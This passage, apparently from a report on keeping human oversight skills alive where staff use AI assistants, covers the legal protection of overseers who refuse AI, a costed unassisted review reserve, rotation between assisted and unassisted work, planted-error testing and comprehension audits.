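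Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to require that technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court relied on this change in ordering the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. These measures mainly concern what others may do with a person's brain or the data from it. An overseer could appeal to the principle of consent to refuse an implant, but that would not by itself entitle them to keep their post.

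An overseer who refuses to use a chatbot has less legal protection, because these rules cover interventions in the nervous system and using a chatbot isn't one. Depending on the country and her contract, she might object on grounds of disability, conscience or the confidentiality of applicants' files. If her moral case is good but her legal case is weak, her protection will depend mostly on whether her employer has a use for people who work without AI.

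### Keeping an unassisted reserve

The agency could maintain a trained group who check a sample of files without AI. The staff time needed depends mainly on how many files the group reads. Suppose assisted overseers handle 10,000 files a year at 60 a day, which takes 167 working days. If the group read a random 1,000 of those files at 20 a day, it would need another 50 days, or 30% more staff time. If it read all 10,000, it would need 500 days, three times as many as the assisted overseers. Reviewing the group's false alarms would take extra time in either case.

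Choosing the reserve's members is harder than paying them. A reserve made up only of refusers would respect their choice and give them useful work, but there may be too few of them, and they may share a distrust of AI that makes them object too often. Rotating everyone through the reserve would supply more members and give more people practice. Turns of several months might work better than alternate days. In the endoscopy studies, unaided detection fell in Poland, where doctors switched between working with and without AI from day to day, but held up in Norway, where doctors had stopped using AI. However, the two studies differ in so many ways that they are weak evidence for how long turns should last.

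Rotation also limits the freedom of an overseer who likes her assistant and reads faster and with less strain because of it, since she would have to give it up for a time. The agency could fairly require this as part of the job, much as airlines require pilots to practice flying by hand. But it should lower her daily target while she works without the assistant, or she will look like a poor performer for doing what it asked. It should also let her keep aids that only help her read, such as software that enlarges text or speaks it aloud.

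Members of the reserve need testing without AI, because Wu and colleagues found that people later did worse without it than their performance with it suggested. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and the agency could do this by planting errors in both assisted and unassisted work. The unaided tests should use unfamiliar files at the normal daily pace, since extra time on a single file can make anyone look competent.

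Planted errors show whether someone catches mistakes, but not whether she understands the work. To test understanding, Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" at companies that develop AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain it, without using AI to analyse it or answer for them. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. An agency's auditor might similarly ask an overseer to explain, from the applicant's documents, why a refusal she approved last week was right.

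A small number of audits would expose a collapse in understanding but could easily miss a slow decline. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet piloted the scheme, and they acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it.

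The reserve's budget should depend mainly on whether it catches errors that the assisted overseers miss. The agency could give both groups the same planted errors and count the ones that only the reserve finds. If there are many, the extra 50 days are justified even if the reserve's overall accuracy is lower. If there are hardly any, the agency should first check whether the reserve's members have had enough time and practice. If they have, it would do better to spend the money on investigating objections, and find the refusers other work without penalising them for their choice.
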